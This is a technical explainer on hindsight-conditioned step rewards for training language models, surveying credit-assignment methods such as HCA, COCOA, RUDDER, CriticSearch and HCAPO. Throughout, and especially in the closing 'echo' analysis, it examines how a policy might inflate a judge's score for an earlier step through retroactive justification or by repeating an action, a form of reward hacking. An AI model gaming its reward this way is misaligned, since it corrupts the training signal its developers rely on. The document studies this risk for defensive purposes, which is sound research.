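# Hindsight-conditioned step rewards and the incentive to rationalize earlier outputs

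## What is a hindsight-conditioned step reward?

A hindsight-conditioned step reward is a score for one step of a language model's attempt at a task, computed after the attempt ends and based partly on later steps. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and is adjusted toward the behavior that received higher numerical rewards. Taking later steps into account makes it possible to reward a step whose value became clear only afterwards. But the model itself writes much of what follows a step, so it may be able to raise a weak step's score by later arguing for it.

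### Rewards for whole attempts and for single steps

The *policy* is the model being trained, which chooses the next piece of text or the next action based on everything so far. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, including everything the policy wrote and everything the environment returned. Each trajectory consists of *steps*, which can be lines of a mathematical argument, calls to a tool such as a search engine, or turns in a conversation.

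The simplest arrangement rewards the policy once per trajectory. This *outcome reward* is usually 1 for a correct final answer or a completed task and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute, because a program can often check the answer, but one number carries little information about a long attempt. Researchers call the task of working out which steps deserve the reward *credit assignment*. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, cites software-engineering agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If such an attempt fails, an outcome reward alone penalizes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it equally. Successful attempts are also rewarded equally, and *AudioRSI* (2026) points out that when models are trained to reason about sound recordings, a lucky guess receives the same reward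 as careful analysis.

Many current systems train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward R with the rewards of the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its R − the group's mean R) / the group's standard deviation of R

The *advantage* measures how much better an attempt did than a baseline. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. One way to compute it is to subtract the mean reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the mean is 0.25, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Every token in an attempt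 gets that attempt's advantage, even if some lines are good and others bad. Some trainers only subtract the mean, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

When all attempts in a group fail, as often happens early in training, their scores all equal the group mean, so comparing them provides no information about the task. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online store. In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 task groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

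A *step reward* is a number assigned to a single step. It can come from a *process reward model*, which learns to score the steps of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a model to predict the labels. They used the model to pick the best of many finished solutions, and left reinforcement learning for later work. A step reward can also come from a *judge*, a model that reads a trajectory and scores it or its steps. Fan and colleagues gave their judge no step labels. For each step, it returned a probability that the step had made progress, and the trainer rescaled these probabilities and added them to the GRPO advantage.

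The trainer also needs a *credit rule*, which determines which rewards apply to which tokens. In Fan and colleagues' system, a step's score affects only the tokens in that step. The step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* instead gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps.

### Scoring with and without the future

Let T be the number of steps in a trajectory, and let J stand for whatever does the scoring, a judge or a process reward model. The *prefix score* of step t uses the trajectory up to and including that step:

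J(t; steps 1 to t)

The *hindsight score* of the same step uses the whole trajectory:

J(t; steps 1 to T)

A score also counts as a hindsight score if the judge sees only some of the later steps. In every case the judge scores step t, and only the evidence about that step changes.

Process reward models commonly produce prefix scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the reward for a step can be the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the solution up to that point. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the same input to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. Although it predicts a future outcome, this estimate is still a prefix score because the model's input excludes the continuation, so nothing the policy writes later can change the score of an earlier step.

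In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a judge score the same actions with and without seeing the rest of the trajectory, using the same question each time. In one ALFWorld task, the goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. When the judge saw only the prefix, it gave 0.79 to storing the cold mug and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole trajectory, the score for storing the cold mug fell to 0.60 and the score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76. A second, redundant look around the room scored low both times, at 0.25 and 0.23. Corrections like these are the main reason to use hindsight scores.

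Feedback on an agent's actions is not always more useful when the model giving it sees the full trajectory. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, gave agents written feedback on a first attempt at a computer task and let them try again. The feedback came either from a model that assessed all actions with the full trajectory in view or from one that assessed each action from its prefix. Of four agents, two did slightly better with the full-trajectory feedback, one did better with the prefix feedback (65.4% of tasks against 62.1%), and one did equally well with both. The agents received the feedback as advice and were not trained on it, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewards.

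### A guess in three steps

Suppose the task is to find the last digit of 7 to the power of 100, and the policy solves it in three steps.

In step 1 it writes that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four powers. It has not computed any of them and offers no reason. The statement happens to be true, but at this point it is an unsupported guess. In step 2 the policy notes that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the number must end in the same digit as 7 to the power of 4, which is 2,401. In step 3 it gives the answer, 1, and it can treat the guess in one of three ways:

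- It can stay silent and state only the answer.
- It can defend the guess, adding that a cycle of four was the natural place to start and that the choice has proved itself.
- It can admit and repair the guess. It writes that it had not checked the cycle, then checks it: the first four powers end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, and the next ends in 7 again. Since the last digit of each power fixes the last digit of the next, the pattern must continue forever.

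All three endings get the same outcome reward because the answer is correct in each. The prefix score of step 1 is also the same, since the text up to that point is identical. Only a hindsight score of step 1 can differ between them. The defense in the second ending is a *retroactive justification*, meaning later text that defends an earlier step without adding evidence or work that makes the step better.

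### What a judge may see afterwards

"What came after" covers four kinds of content, which differ in where they come from.

| Later content | Who produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's response | The environment | The microwave opens |
| The final outcome | An answer checker, or the task itself | The checker accepts the answer 1 |
| Later work that uses the step | The policy | Step 2 applies the cycle to the exponent; a repaired step 3 proves it |
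| Commentary on the step | The policy | Step 3 calls the cycle the natural place to start |

The policy writes the work and the commentary, while it only influences the response and the outcome through its actions. Work is easier for a reader to check than commentary. A reader can redo the multiplication to check the digits 7, 9, 3 and 1, but a remark that the guess was natural contains nothing to recompute. One passage can contain both work and commentary. For example, the repaired ending begins with the admission, which is commentary, and continues with the proof, which is work.

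Existing judges receive different information about the agent's attempt. In the mug experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the judge the agent's actions and the environment's observations but not the agent's reasoning. They also masked the labels that report success, and on WebShop they replaced the closing page, which displays a score, with a neutral sentence. Fan and colleagues also supplied a log of actions and observations, but its last line recorded whether the attempt had succeeded. In *DENSE*, the full-trajectory feedback came from a model that also received the agent's messages but not the test results. Those messages could include the policy's own commentary, which has little room to appear in a log of only actions and observations.

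Studies differ on where the prefix ends. The mug experiment and *DENSE* ended it just before the environment's response to the action, whereas Fan and colleagues counted the response as part of the step. A further measurement in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* indicates that this choice matters, even though the policy does not write the response. Across 2,849 actions, adding only the immediate response to what the judge saw moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in its trajectory's ranking, compared with 3.30 places when the judge saw the whole trajectory.

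### Was the step sound, and did it help?

A judge's score also depends on whether it evaluates if the step was sound, given the information available when the policy took it, or if the step turned out to help. These two criteria are easy to confuse because sound steps usually help.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of sound reasoning. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it, and a solution that contains a wrong step stays wrong however it continues. (The paper's main analysis leaves out solutions that correct themselves.) By this standard the guess about the powers of 7 is wrong, even though it is true, because nothing before it supports it. When the policy wrote "four", it had no better grounds than it would have had for "five". The same reasoning with "five" would have led to the wrong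 answer, 7, since 100 is a multiple of 5 and 7 to the power of 5 is 16,807.

Whether the guess helped depends on the goal. If only the digit matters, it helped in all three endings, because step 2 built on it and the answer came out right. If the goal is a solution that a reader can rely on, the guess alone leaves a gap in the argument. The proof in the repaired ending fills that gap, which makes step 1 a useful lemma (a supporting result) in a complete argument. The defense leaves the gap open. Neither the proof nor the defense makes the original guess sound, because the policy had no grounds for the claim when it made it.

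Later text can, however, help a judge tell whether a step was sound. A contradiction near the end of a long calculation may expose a sign error near the beginning that the judge had overlooked. But later text can also mislead a judge about an earlier step.

Many scores blend the two questions. Lightman and colleagues asked their labelers to mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and allowed a neutral mark for a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two questions more sharply and measures the effect of ignoring the difference. A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and to count the step as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. This measures the step's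 prospects rather than its correctness, so a lucky guess would probably pass. On a test of finding the first error in a solution, a process reward model trained on 860,000 solutions labeled this way scored 40.1 out of 100. A model trained on the same solutions, with labels from a judge that checked each step, scored 46.5, and one trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5.

The judges in the two ALFWorld studies had to decide whether steps were useful. Fan and colleagues asked whether a step made progress toward completing the task. Liu and colleagues, in the mug experiment, asked whether an action made a useful contribution to the goal, and added the warning "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful." This warning is meant to keep a good outcome from raising the score of every earlier step. It doesn't address whether the policy had grounds for the step, so a guess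 that turned out to help can still score well, and it should, because the question is about usefulness.

Some increases in a hindsight score are therefore deserved. If the policy proves its guess, a judge of usefulness has good reason to score step 1 higher. But if the policy only praises its guess, step 1 is as sound and useful as it was in the silent ending, so any increase is the judge's error. The question is whether training on hindsight scores makes such praise more likely, which depends on both the judge and the credit rule. If it does, the next question is whether changing either one can prevent the praise without also removing the credit for the proof and the opened microwave.

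## How does reinforcement learning use the future to credit past actions?

Researchers developed methods for crediting an action in light of later events before they began asking language models to judge steps. These earlier methods use probabilities instead of a judge's opinion, and researchers tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. Several of them give each action the right credit on average if the probabilities are exact. The conditions for this result matter for language models, because a transcript of later text often violates them.

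### Ordinary credit and its noise

In this literature, the *state* s is the situation in which the policy chooses an action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses a. The *return* G is the total reward that follows. Two averages define the credit an action deserves:

Q(s, a) = the average return after action a in state s

V(s) = the average return in state s, over all the actions the policy might choose

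The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose an agent can answer a question by looking up the answer, which succeeds 90% of the time, or from memory, which succeeds 30% of the time. It currently chooses each option half the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so Q is 0.9 for looking up and 0.3 for memory, and V is 0.6. The advantage is therefore +0.3 for looking up and −0.3 for memory.

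The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. The simplest method, REINFORCE, credits each action with whatever return followed it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the fallacy of *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). This *Monte Carlo* method averages over sampled attempts. Its estimates are *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, but they have high *variance*, meaning they scatter widely, because the return also reflects luck and every other action. Trainers reduce the variance by subtracting a *baseline*, usually an estimate of V(s). The group mean in GRPO has the same purpose.

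Even with a perfect baseline, a lucky success from memory gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, which makes answering from memory more likely. Only the failures correct this. They get −0.6 each and happen 70% of the time, so the average for answering from memory is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3.

### Hindsight Credit Assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the usual question. They asked how likely it is, given what happened later, that the policy had chosen a particular action. Let f be some fact about the future, such as the final return or a state the agent reached. The *hindsight distribution* h(a | s, f) is the probability that the policy chose a in state s, given that f followed. Bayes' rule connects it to the policy:

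h(a | s, f) = π(a | s) × P(f | s, a) / P(f | s)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives the ratio at the center of the method, known as HCA:

h(a | s, f) / π(a | s) = P(f | s, a) / P(f | s)

The ratio measures how much more likely f is after action a than on average. A ratio above 1 means the action made f more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it didn't change the likelihood of f.

In the example, the agent looks up the answer and succeeds in 45% of all attempts, and it answers from memory and succeeds in 15%, so it succeeds in 60% overall. Therefore h(look up | success) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the ratio is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. Failures earn nothing, so the value of looking up is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which matches the success rate when the agent looks up the answer. For memory, the hindsight probability is 0.25, the ratio is 0.5 and the value is 0.3.

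The general version of this calculation conditions on the return:

Q(s, a) = average over all trajectories from s of [ h(a | s, G) / π(a | s) × G ]

The average covers all trajectories from s, including those in which the agent took a different action. A single success therefore adds 1.5 to the running estimate for looking up and 0.5 to the one for memory, whichever the agent used, whereas with REINFORCE the agent would learn only about the action it took.

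Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a form that uses only trajectories beginning with the action in question, and turns the ratio upside down:

advantage of a = average over trajectories starting with a of [ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) × G ]

A success after looking up now gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.75 = 1/3. Since 90% of look-ups succeed, the average credit for looking up is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, which is the correct advantage. A success from memory gets 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1, so even a success counts against answering from memory, because successes usually come from looking things up.

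The *state-conditional* form treats each reward separately. It weights the reward R_k, which arrives k steps later, by the ratio for the state s_k in which it arrives. Leaving out any discount for delay, and writing r(s, a) for the immediate reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over trajectories from s of the sum over k ≥ 1 of [ h(a | s, s_k) / π(a | s) × R_k ]

In the matching formula for the advantage, the weight becomes the ratio minus 1. If an action had no influence on reaching a state, the weight is zero and the reward found there does not count toward the action's credit.

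All these formulas assume that h is known. In practice, the trainer fits a classifier that predicts the action from the state and the later outcome. This is an ordinary prediction problem, but the right answer changes whenever the policy changes, and small errors in a probability can produce large errors in a ratio. *HINDSIGHT-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) found that the learned ratios varied so much during training that they hindered learning. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 made training more stable, but the results were still suboptimal.

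### What if the future reveals the action?

If f includes the agent's log of how it found the answer, then f identifies the action the agent took. The hindsight probability is therefore 1 for that action and 0 for the other.

The identity still holds. After a successful look-up the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and such attempts make up 45% of the total, so the estimate is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. But a success from memory now contributes nothing to the estimate for looking up, and the method has lost its advantage over REINFORCE. The general argument is short. Write ∇ for the change in the policy's parameters that most increases a quantity. HCA updates the policy by

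sum over actions a of [ ∇π(a | s) × h(a | s, f) / π(a | s) × G ]

If h is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others, only the chosen action's term remains, ∇π / π × G, which is the REINFORCE update. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023) that their simplified version of HCA reduces to REINFORCE whenever each sequence of actions leads to its own state.

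In the standard formulation, which Zhang sets out, the state of a reasoning language model is the prompt plus every token written so far, so each later state contains every earlier step verbatim. Exact HCA conditioned on the full transcript would therefore give plain Monte Carlo credit, however informative the later text might seem to a reader.

The upside-down form, with h on the bottom, can give wrong answers. Meulemans and colleagues describe a choice between two options with rewards of 1 and −2, which the policy picks with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The average return is 0, so the true advantages are 1 and −2. Since the reward reveals the choice, h is 1 for the chosen option, and the formula gives advantages of 1/3 and −4/3 instead. Its proof assumes that every return possible from the state is also possible after the action, which is false here. The form with h on top does not need this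 assumption and gives the correct values.

### Conditioning on less of the future

Meulemans and colleagues responded by telling the hindsight model less. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with a *rewarding outcome* u. This can be the reward itself or a set of learned features of the object that produced it. The contribution of an action to the outcome is

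w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

COCOA is unbiased if the contributions are exact and u fully predicts the reward, meaning that once u is known, the earlier state and action give no further information about the reward. Adding more detail to u than this requires can increase the variance. For a simplified case with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues proved that the variance cannot rise as u carries less information about earlier actions. Conditioning on the reward alone gives the lowest variance of the family, and REINFORCE gives the highest.

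One experiment compared COCOA, HCA and REINFORCE in a corridor where the agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of random value, and finally needs the key to reach a treasure 100 steps later. Because the state records whether the agent has the key, HCA linked the decision about the key to every apple along the way, and the noise buried the signal from the treasure. With exact probabilities, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. Conditioning on too little information can also cause problems. When some apples were worth exactly as much as the treasure, the version of COCOA that conditioned on the reward alone could not distinguish them from the treasure and did noticeably worse.

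COCOA weights later rewards by hindsight but credits the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a successor, R-HCA, which applies the hindsight ratio to both. In a simple two-action test with exact probabilities, this cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. The paper proves that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems, or in longer ones where only the final step earns a reward. In other settings it can be higher.

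Their experiments also show when hindsight helps. In one game, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. Partway through, its controls freeze, and it receives random rewards at every step until the end. When the controls froze after 4 of 39 steps and the random rewards were large, R-HCA learned well, while a standard *actor-critic* method, which trains a value estimate alongside the policy, failed almost entirely. With small random rewards, the actor-critic method did best at nearly every freezing point. It also did far better on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game with frequent, informative rewards. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that those rewards depend on too many things at once, including speed, tilt and leg contact, for a hindsight model to work out which action earned them.

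### Using the future as a baseline

Mesnard and colleagues instead used the future to improve the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the return, without changing the return itself.

In one example, Alice is learning soccer and plays badly with a teammate she has never met, Megan, who turns out to be excellent and wins them the game. An ordinary baseline is calculated as if Megan were average, so it predicts an even chance of winning, and Alice's mistakes get credit for the victory. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would have predicted the win, leaving Alice's actions with almost no credit. Using this information is fair, even though Alice learned it only later, because her actions did not affect Megan's skill.

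The same correction works in the question-answering example. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the agent can't tell which is which until afterwards. The success rates are:

| | Look up | Memory | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Hard question | 80% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Average | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |

With the separate baselines, looking up has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on easy questions and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on hard ones. The average is still 0.3, so the new baselines introduce no bias. The average squared difference between return and baseline falls from 0.24 to 0.20, because the baseline now accounts for the luck of getting an easy or hard question.

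But if the baseline depends on which action the agent took, it would be 0.9 after looking up the answer and 0.3 after answering from memory. Subtracting it leaves both actions with an average advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent attributes every result to chance.

Their condition for avoiding this is *independence*, which means that, given the state, whatever the baseline uses from the future (Φ) must carry no information about the action receiving credit. The trainer can then subtract V(s, Φ), the average return given both s and Φ, from G without introducing bias, and the advantage estimate has no more variance than with the ordinary baseline. If Φ does depend on the action, the baseline needs a correction factor, π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ), which can itself add variance. This correction is unavailable when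 Φ rules out actions the policy could have chosen, as it does when Φ is the action itself. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies the independent version as a special case of future-conditional advantages.

It is hard to guarantee that Φ, the information a network extracts from a whole trajectory, is independent of the action. Mesnard and colleagues trained a second network to guess the action from Φ, and penalized the first network when Φ improved the guesses. On a task with noisy rewards, performance dropped sharply when they weakened this penalty. Even at full strength, the penalty did not remove all information about the action from Φ. When the rewards contained very little noise, their method did worse than at higher noise levels because it attributed part of the agent's own success to luck.

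HCA measures credit through the statistical link between the outcome and the action, whereas a hindsight baseline is safe only if the future information it uses has no such link to the action. A baseline could include the difficulty of a question if the agent's choice did not affect that difficulty, but it could not include a later remark defending the choice to answer from memory, since the remark reveals the choice.

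### Dividing up a fixed return

A third approach turns one delayed reward into many step rewards. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, require the new step rewards in each trajectory to add up to the original return. They call the original and redistributed tasks *strictly return-equivalent* because every trajectory earns the same total in both. Every policy therefore has the same expected total in both tasks, so the best policies are also the same.

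Many redistributions satisfy this rule, and some help learning more than others. The ideal one pays each action, on average, the change in expected return that it brings about, so that no expected reward remains for later. RUDDER approximates this by training a network on completed trajectories to predict the final return at each point, and paying each step the change in the prediction. In the example, with perfect predictions:

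| | Before the choice | For the choice | For the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, success | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Look up, failure | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Memory, success | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.7 | 1 |
| Memory, failure | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The choice gets credit equal to its true advantage whatever happens next, and the final entry accounts for luck. Once the agent has chosen to look up the answer, the expected remaining reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

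Each prediction uses only the steps so far, so these step rewards are prefix scores. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two techniques that trace the final prediction back through the whole sequence, which would make the step rewards hindsight scores. They preferred the simple differences between predictions because using later information can produce rewards with high variance. They also identified a problem called *explaining away*. If a later state records what an earlier action achieved, the network can base its prediction on that state, and the action that led to the reward gets no credit.

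The fixed total limits what a later justification could gain, because raising the reward for an early step lowers the other rewards in the trajectory by the same combined amount. A judge that scores every step separately has no fixed total to divide and can rate all of them highly. RUDDER's guarantee applies only to a policy trained to maximize the total. If the trainer rewards each step only with its own share, the fixed total does not protect against a share that is too large.

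### When is the credit causal?

Developers want a step's credit to measure what the step caused. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models includes two results on when this is possible.

One way to measure a step's effect is to return to the exact situation before it, run both the original action and an alternative, and continue both branches with the same rules, policy and reward computation. If the alternative is drawn from a reference distribution chosen in advance, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the original action's effect relative to that reference. The effect depends on the reference. Suppose looking up an answer has an expected return of 0.9 and answering from memory has one of 0.3. Looking up then raises expected return by 0.6 compared with answering from memory, but by only 0.3 compared with a policy that usually does each half the time.

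Restoring the situation can be difficult. Giving a model the same text again may not recreate its internal computation exactly, and it does not reset a website or database that the agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance.

The second result shows what can go wrong without such experiments. Suppose a hidden coin lands on 0 or 1. The agent's action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. The log contains the action and the reward but not the coin. The following two worlds would produce identical logs:

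| Coin | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing 1 over 0 adds half a point on average. In world 2, the same choice subtracts half a point on average. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the rewards can distinguish the two worlds, even with more data of the same kind, so it cannot determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

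The HCA calculation is consistent with this, because the agent in that example picked its action at random given the state, so nothing hidden could have influenced both the choice and the result. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under this condition, the contributions they compute from observed behavior equal the causal ones. Zhang gives two general requirements for learning causal credit from logs. Among cases with the same relevant state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each option would have done, and every action being compared must have some chance of occurring. A log that omits the agent's reasoning may fail the first requirement, because the reasoning can affect both the current action and the quality of later ones. The second is hard to rely on with long transcripts, because the same prefix seldom occurs twice unless someone restarts from it.

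Zhang ranks claims about credit by the strength of their evidence. The strongest rest on experiments from restored states, followed by observational comparisons that meet these requirements, counterfactuals that depend on a model of the world, and finally predictions and other proxies. Scores from judges and process reward models belong in the last two groups unless someone has calibrated them against real continuations or interventions. A judge's hindsight score can still be useful for training, but the proofs behind HCA, COCOA and RUDDER don't apply to it just because the judge has read the ending.

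## How do language-model methods score a step after seeing what followed?

Current methods use what followed a step to score it in two main ways. Some have a model read the finished trajectory and label or grade each step. Others estimate the ratio at the center of HCA, either from the probabilities a language model assigns to past actions or from how often attempts succeed. The difference matters for retroactive justification because a later defense of a step can raise its score only if the defense is part of the input used to compute that score.

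### A critic that reads the whole search

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions that require several facts, with a Wikipedia search engine. The policy can search up to four times, and it writes out its reasoning before each search and before the answer. When the attempt ends, a second model, the critic, reads the question, the correct answer and the entire trajectory, including the policy's reasoning. It writes an analysis and then labels each search Good or Bad. The critic stays fixed during training.

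A search is Good if it contributes to the final answer or returns partly useful information. It is Bad if it repeats an earlier search, returns redundant or misleading information, or fails because the query is unclear. Good counts as 1 and Bad as 0, and the trainer divides each label by the number of Good labels in the attempt:

turn advantage = label / (number of Good labels + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero when every search is Bad. In an attempt with three Good searches and one Bad one, each Good search gets about 1/3 and the Bad one gets 0. The turn advantage is never negative, and the shares add up to almost exactly 1 whenever at least one search is Good. The trainer then mixes it with the usual GRPO advantage:

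advantage = α × turn advantage + (1 − α) × GRPO advantage

Zhang and colleagues tried three values of α, and 0.25 worked best. If the attempt failed with a GRPO advantage of −0.6, each Good search gets −0.37 and the Bad one gets −0.45. Training therefore makes all four searches less likely, with a slightly stronger push against the Bad one. Each value applies to the tokens the policy wrote in that turn, both reasoning and query. The text returned by the search engine receives no training signal.

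A 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic of the same size averaged 38.4% exactly correct answers across four question sets, compared with 35.3% with the outcome reward alone. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved from 31.0% to 34.3%. A larger critic raised the 3-billion-parameter policy to 36.5%, but the 7-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse with it, at about 37.7%, because of a drop on one of the four sets.

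Some of the improvement may come from longer training. Training on the outcome reward alone collapsed after around 400 of the planned 800 steps, and the reported scores come from the last checkpoint before any collapse. The experiments also don't isolate the value of hindsight, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a version whose critic saw only the prefix. They did test removing the correct answer from the critic's input, and the 7-billion-parameter policy then averaged 36.6%.

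They also compared the critic's labels with those of human evaluators on 20 trajectories. The strongest model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the humans about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as a Monte Carlo method that ran ten continuations from each action. Labels that gave every search the outcome of the whole attempt agreed least with the humans.

The policy's commentary can easily reach this critic. The instructions require the policy to reason whenever it receives new information, so it comments on the results after almost every search. In one attempt to find a band formed in Oxford, the policy searched for Radiohead and then wrote that Radiohead came from Abingdon, not Oxford. That remark was accurate and helped it choose the next search. A remark that overstated what a search had contributed would also reach the critic, though the critic could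 check it against the search results, which are also in its input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using only two labels reduces the risk of *reward hacking* (raising a reward without achieving what it is supposed to measure), but they did not test this.

### Reading backward, seeing the answer and predicting the future

The *Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) scores the steps of a mathematical solution twice, once in the usual order and once in reverse. In the reverse pass, the model has already read the later steps when it scores an earlier one. Combining the two passes makes each step's score depend partly on what followed it. If a later sentence praised step 1, the model would read that praise, along with the later calculations, before scoring step 1 in the reverse pass.

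*SWEET-RL* (2025) trains an agent that works with a simulated user to write a program or design a web page. Its critic scores each turn using the conversation up to that turn and the reference solution, which the policy is never shown. The critic is not given what the policy wrote next, so its output is a prefix score with privileged information, and later commentary cannot change it.

BiRM, from *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), estimates whether the steps so far are correct and how likely the solution is to succeed. Its input stops at the current step, so both estimates are prefix scores. It is a different method from the similarly named Bidirectional Process Reward Model.

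### Scoring actions with the policy's own probabilities

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted HCA to language models without training a separate hindsight model. Their method, HCAPO, starts from the HCA ratio and multiplies it by the final reward R, discounted for distance from the end:

credited return of step t = h(a | s, final state) / π(a | s) × γ^(T − t) × R

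The discount γ is 0.95. In the household and shopping tasks, R is 10 for success and 0 for failure.

To estimate h, the trainer adds the final state to the policy's prompt for step t and has the same model compute the probability of the action it took. The model writes nothing new in this pass. The hindsight score H is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the action's tokens, raised to the power 1/5 to make extreme values milder. An action with a mean token probability of 0.5 therefore scores 0.87, and one with 0.95 scores 0.99. The trainer turns H into a weight that replaces the ratio:

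weight of step t = H of step t / mean H over all steps in the attempt, clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2

It then standardizes the credited returns within the group of attempts and sets negative values in successful attempts to zero, a rule that Tan and colleagues call "do-no-harm". It adds the result to the GRPO advantage and applies the sum to the tokens of that step.

This weight differs from the HCA ratio in its denominator. HCA divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues substitute an average, which they justify by noting that an action's ordinary probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. But their average is taken over different actions, given a single outcome. An action that was obvious from the start, such as picking up the only mug in the room, can therefore get a high weight even if knowing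 the outcome makes it no more likely.

In the reported results, replacing GRPO with HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the rate rose from 72.8% to 87.0% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 68.5% on WebShop. Hindsight scoring took about 8% of the training time.

The scoring model sometimes gave low scores to preparatory actions, such as walking to an object or opening a container, even when the final action depended on them. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged each step's credited return with that of the next step. This smoothing raised the larger policy's success rate on ALFWorld to 96.9%.

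They also report that redundant actions became rarer during training on WebShop. However, they defined an action as redundant if its hindsight score, without the power of 1/5, was 0.9 or lower. Training rewards actions with relatively high hindsight scores, so this decline is not independent evidence that the policy improved. Attempts also became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which is better evidence of improvement.

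### Could an echo raise an action's credit?

Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text that already appears in their prompt. If a later remark repeats an earlier action and is included in the hindsight prompt, the action's tokens could become more likely whether or not the action helped. Tan and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is an analysis of their formulas.

To score a step in hindsight, a model first needs the later text in its prompt. Tan and colleagues define a state as the current observation plus the action history, but they don't print the hindsight prompt, so it is unclear how much of the history the "final state" includes. If it included every action word for word, the model could copy them all. Every H and every weight would then be close to 1, and the scores would give little information about individual steps.

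Echoing only one action, by contrast, would raise its weight and slightly lower the others. Suppose an attempt has ten actions, each with a mean token probability of 0.5 in the hindsight prompt. Every H is then 0.87 and every weight is 1. If an echo raises the probability for one action to 0.95, its H becomes 0.99. The mean H rises to 0.88, so the echoed action's weight rises to 1.12 and the other nine weights fall to 0.99.

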